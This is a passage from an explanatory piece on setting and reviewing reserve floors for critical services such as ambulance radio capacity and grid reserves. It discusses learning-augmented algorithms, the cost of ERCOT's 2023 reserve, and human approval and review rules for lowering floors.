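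In some problems, partly trusting advice helps little when the advice is good and hurts a lot when it is bad. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) gives formulas for a phone that has to decide when to send updates. When *R*, the problem's main parameter, is 10, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 improves the ratio under good advice from 10.5 to 10.3 but worsens the ratio under bad advice from 10.5 to 20.5. For large *R*, the best policy is either to trust the advice fully or to ignore it.

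*Consistency-Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages* (2026) extends these methods to dividing resources among demands that arrive in several stages. The operator chooses what share of the best possible result to guarantee even when predictions are bad, and the paper gives the share it can then get when predictions are good. If the operator sets the guarantee to zero, it can get 100% with good predictions.

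*Learning-Augmented Online Allocation under Unreliable Advice* (2026) combines advice with a cautious fallback and a correction for groups that have received too little. Its experiments use data derived from film ratings, so they are weak evidence about power grids or ambulances.

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) presents a method that must stay close to the advice and takes the most cautious action within that limit. This may suit a battery that trades electricity for profit. The hospital's battery should instead always keep its minimum charge and apply the advice only to the charge above it.

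All these ratios limit total cost, so an allocation can stay within a ratio of 3 for the year and still leave the ambulances with nothing for an hour. An operator who uses such an algorithm still needs the floor, which limits what one class can lose in one slot.

An and colleagues examine how much forecasts help when demand drifts. If the operator knows how strongly demand can drift but not how accurate the forecasts are, a single policy does about as well as the better of two simple policies, one that trusts the forecasts and one that ignores them. They prove that if the operator knows neither, no policy can reliably benefit from the forecasts.

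Their data from two stores of one drugstore chain show how much forecast accuracy can vary. The same forecasting method cut stocking costs from $28,303 to $14,454 at one store and raised them from $23,460 to $35,600 at the other. With their policy, costs were $14,454 at the first store and $23,899 at the second. The averages are encouraging, but these figures again measure total cost, and the worst day matters more to a hospital.

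### Wide margins or less waste

Supporters of wide fixed margins can point out that the penalty for setting the floor three blocks too low was more than six times the penalty for setting it three too high, and that emergencies don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose that 1% of the time a major accident raises the ambulances' demand to 40 blocks. With penalties of 1 for an idle block and 50 for a missing one, the formula still gives a floor of only 14.7, because it allows a shortfall about 2% of the time and the accidents account for only 1%. Once the penalty for a missing block is more than 99 times that for an idle one, the best floor jumps to 40.

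Two careful people could disagree about whether the right cost is 80 or 120, and one would choose a floor less than half the size of the other's. This is a good reason to cover specific emergencies directly, as Elia does with the largest single failure, and to use the formula only for everyday variation.

Forecasts can also be least reliable in an emergency, as Hussain and colleagues' controller showed when traffic suddenly rose.

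A margin can be too wide if it is set to cover every case. The Nordic grid operators chose to cover 99.5% of cases in one of their reserve calculations. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* reports that covering 99% or less consistently put the grid's security limits at risk, while covering 100% let a few extreme readings inflate the reserve.

The critics' best-known case is from Texas, where ERCOT began paying plants in June 2023 to stand by as a new kind of reserve. These plants had to respond quickly, so the most flexible and efficient ones were often on standby while more expensive ones produced the power. A member of the state's utility commission warned of this in a memo that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Got Early Warnings About Costly Grid Policy, Records Show* (2024). On 20 June the price of power hit its cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, even though a key measure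 of the grid's health looked fairly normal.

The *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (McDonald, 2024), by the director of ERCOT's independent market monitor, estimates that the reserve doubled real-time energy prices from June to December and caused over $12 billion in excess cost. All the real-time energy in Texas that year was worth about $30 billion. *Weather and thermal plant outages rather than ancillary services*, by the consultancy Aurora, disagrees and attributes the price spikes mainly to extreme heat and thermal plant failures.

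Both causes were present, and separating them requires a model of what prices would have been without the reserve. The $12 billion estimate therefore depends on that model, though the mechanism in the memo is plausible whatever the true amount.

Static reservation can also deny service outright. If the ambulances use only 10 of their 20 reserved blocks and nobody else may borrow the rest, the 10 idle blocks could have carried 50 voice calls at 500 kbit/s per block, perhaps including the community nurse's.

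Much of this waste depends more on when the operator releases a reserve than on how large the reserve is. Potomac Economics (2024), the monitor's firm, estimated that ERCOT's holding back too much of the reserve during a winter storm in January 2024 cost more than $90 million in three days. A base station can release its reserve automatically because a borrowed block is free again in the next slot, so a wide floor wastes little capacity there. A grid operator can't lend out and recall a standby power plant as easily, so it has to choose both the size of the reserve and the release rule more carefully.

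Better forecasts may also save capacity without narrowing the margin. Great Britain's grid operator used to recalculate its reserve only twice a year, when the clocks change. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) reports that a learned model recommended an average of 380 MW less reserve against shortages while following the operator's chosen level of risk more closely. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, an account by the model's developers, says that experts can change that level to suit the situation. The 380 MW figure comes from the project itself and doesn't show how the model would behave in an emergency unlike its training data.

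### Changing a floor and changing it back

The learned program should have no part in approving a lower floor, and neither should anyone who profits from the freed capacity. In Belgium, Elia proposes the rules and the national regulator, CREG, decides on them after public comment. Elia (2023) consulted the public on the fallback for technical faults in the learned program for automatic reserve. In Great Britain, the regulator has two months to decide on changes to the terms for balancing the grid, according to Ofgem's *Balancing Reserve Amendments to the terms and conditions related to balancing*.

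A formal process can still let a floor weaken unnoticed. CREG asked Elia to lower the third of its three minimums by subtracting imbalances that neighbouring countries cancel out. Elia disagreed with CREG's reading of the EU rules but accepted the change, because the other two minimums determined the reserve at the time and it expected no effect in the short term. If the largest power plants closed, the third minimum could come to determine the reserve, and by then few people might remember that it had been lowered. A reviewer should therefore test each minimum on its own.

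The operator also needs a rule for when to review the floor. With a floor of 14.1 and a mean of 10, a daily busy-hour reading should exceed the floor on about one day in 50. The operator could review the floor whenever this happens on three or more days within 20. If demand hasn't changed and the days are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a 20-day period is about 0.7%. If the mean has drifted to 13, the rule would trigger a review about 95% of the time. It would catch a smaller drift, to 11, only about one time in nine, so the operator should also track the average.

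A new method can run beside the old one before it controls anything. National Grid ESO planned to do this with its learned model, whose recommendations staff could compare with the existing reserve. It also set points at which it could stop the project, the first if the data were too poor and the second after comparing the model with the old method. The software shows which inputs contributed to each recommendation and checks whether its data have drifted. The same test at the base station would record how often demand exceeded the proposed floor while the old floor stayed in force. A trial of a few months may include no major accident, so the operator should also test the proposed floor against the demand recorded during past accidents.

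A floor that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, so raising it should be easier than lowering it. A duty engineer could raise the floor for ambulances immediately, up to a fixed limit, for 24 hours. Lowering it could require a second person's approval, a year of demand records and an expiry date, after which the old floor returns unless someone renews the change.

The operator can restore the old floor only if the capacity is still available. Linux developers faced this problem when they debated releasing idle processor reservations. If the operator lowers the ambulances' floor from 20 blocks to 15 and sells the other five to a business under a guaranteed contract, it can't restore the floor without breaking that contract. Until the trial ends, the operator should lend those five blocks only to users without a guarantee.
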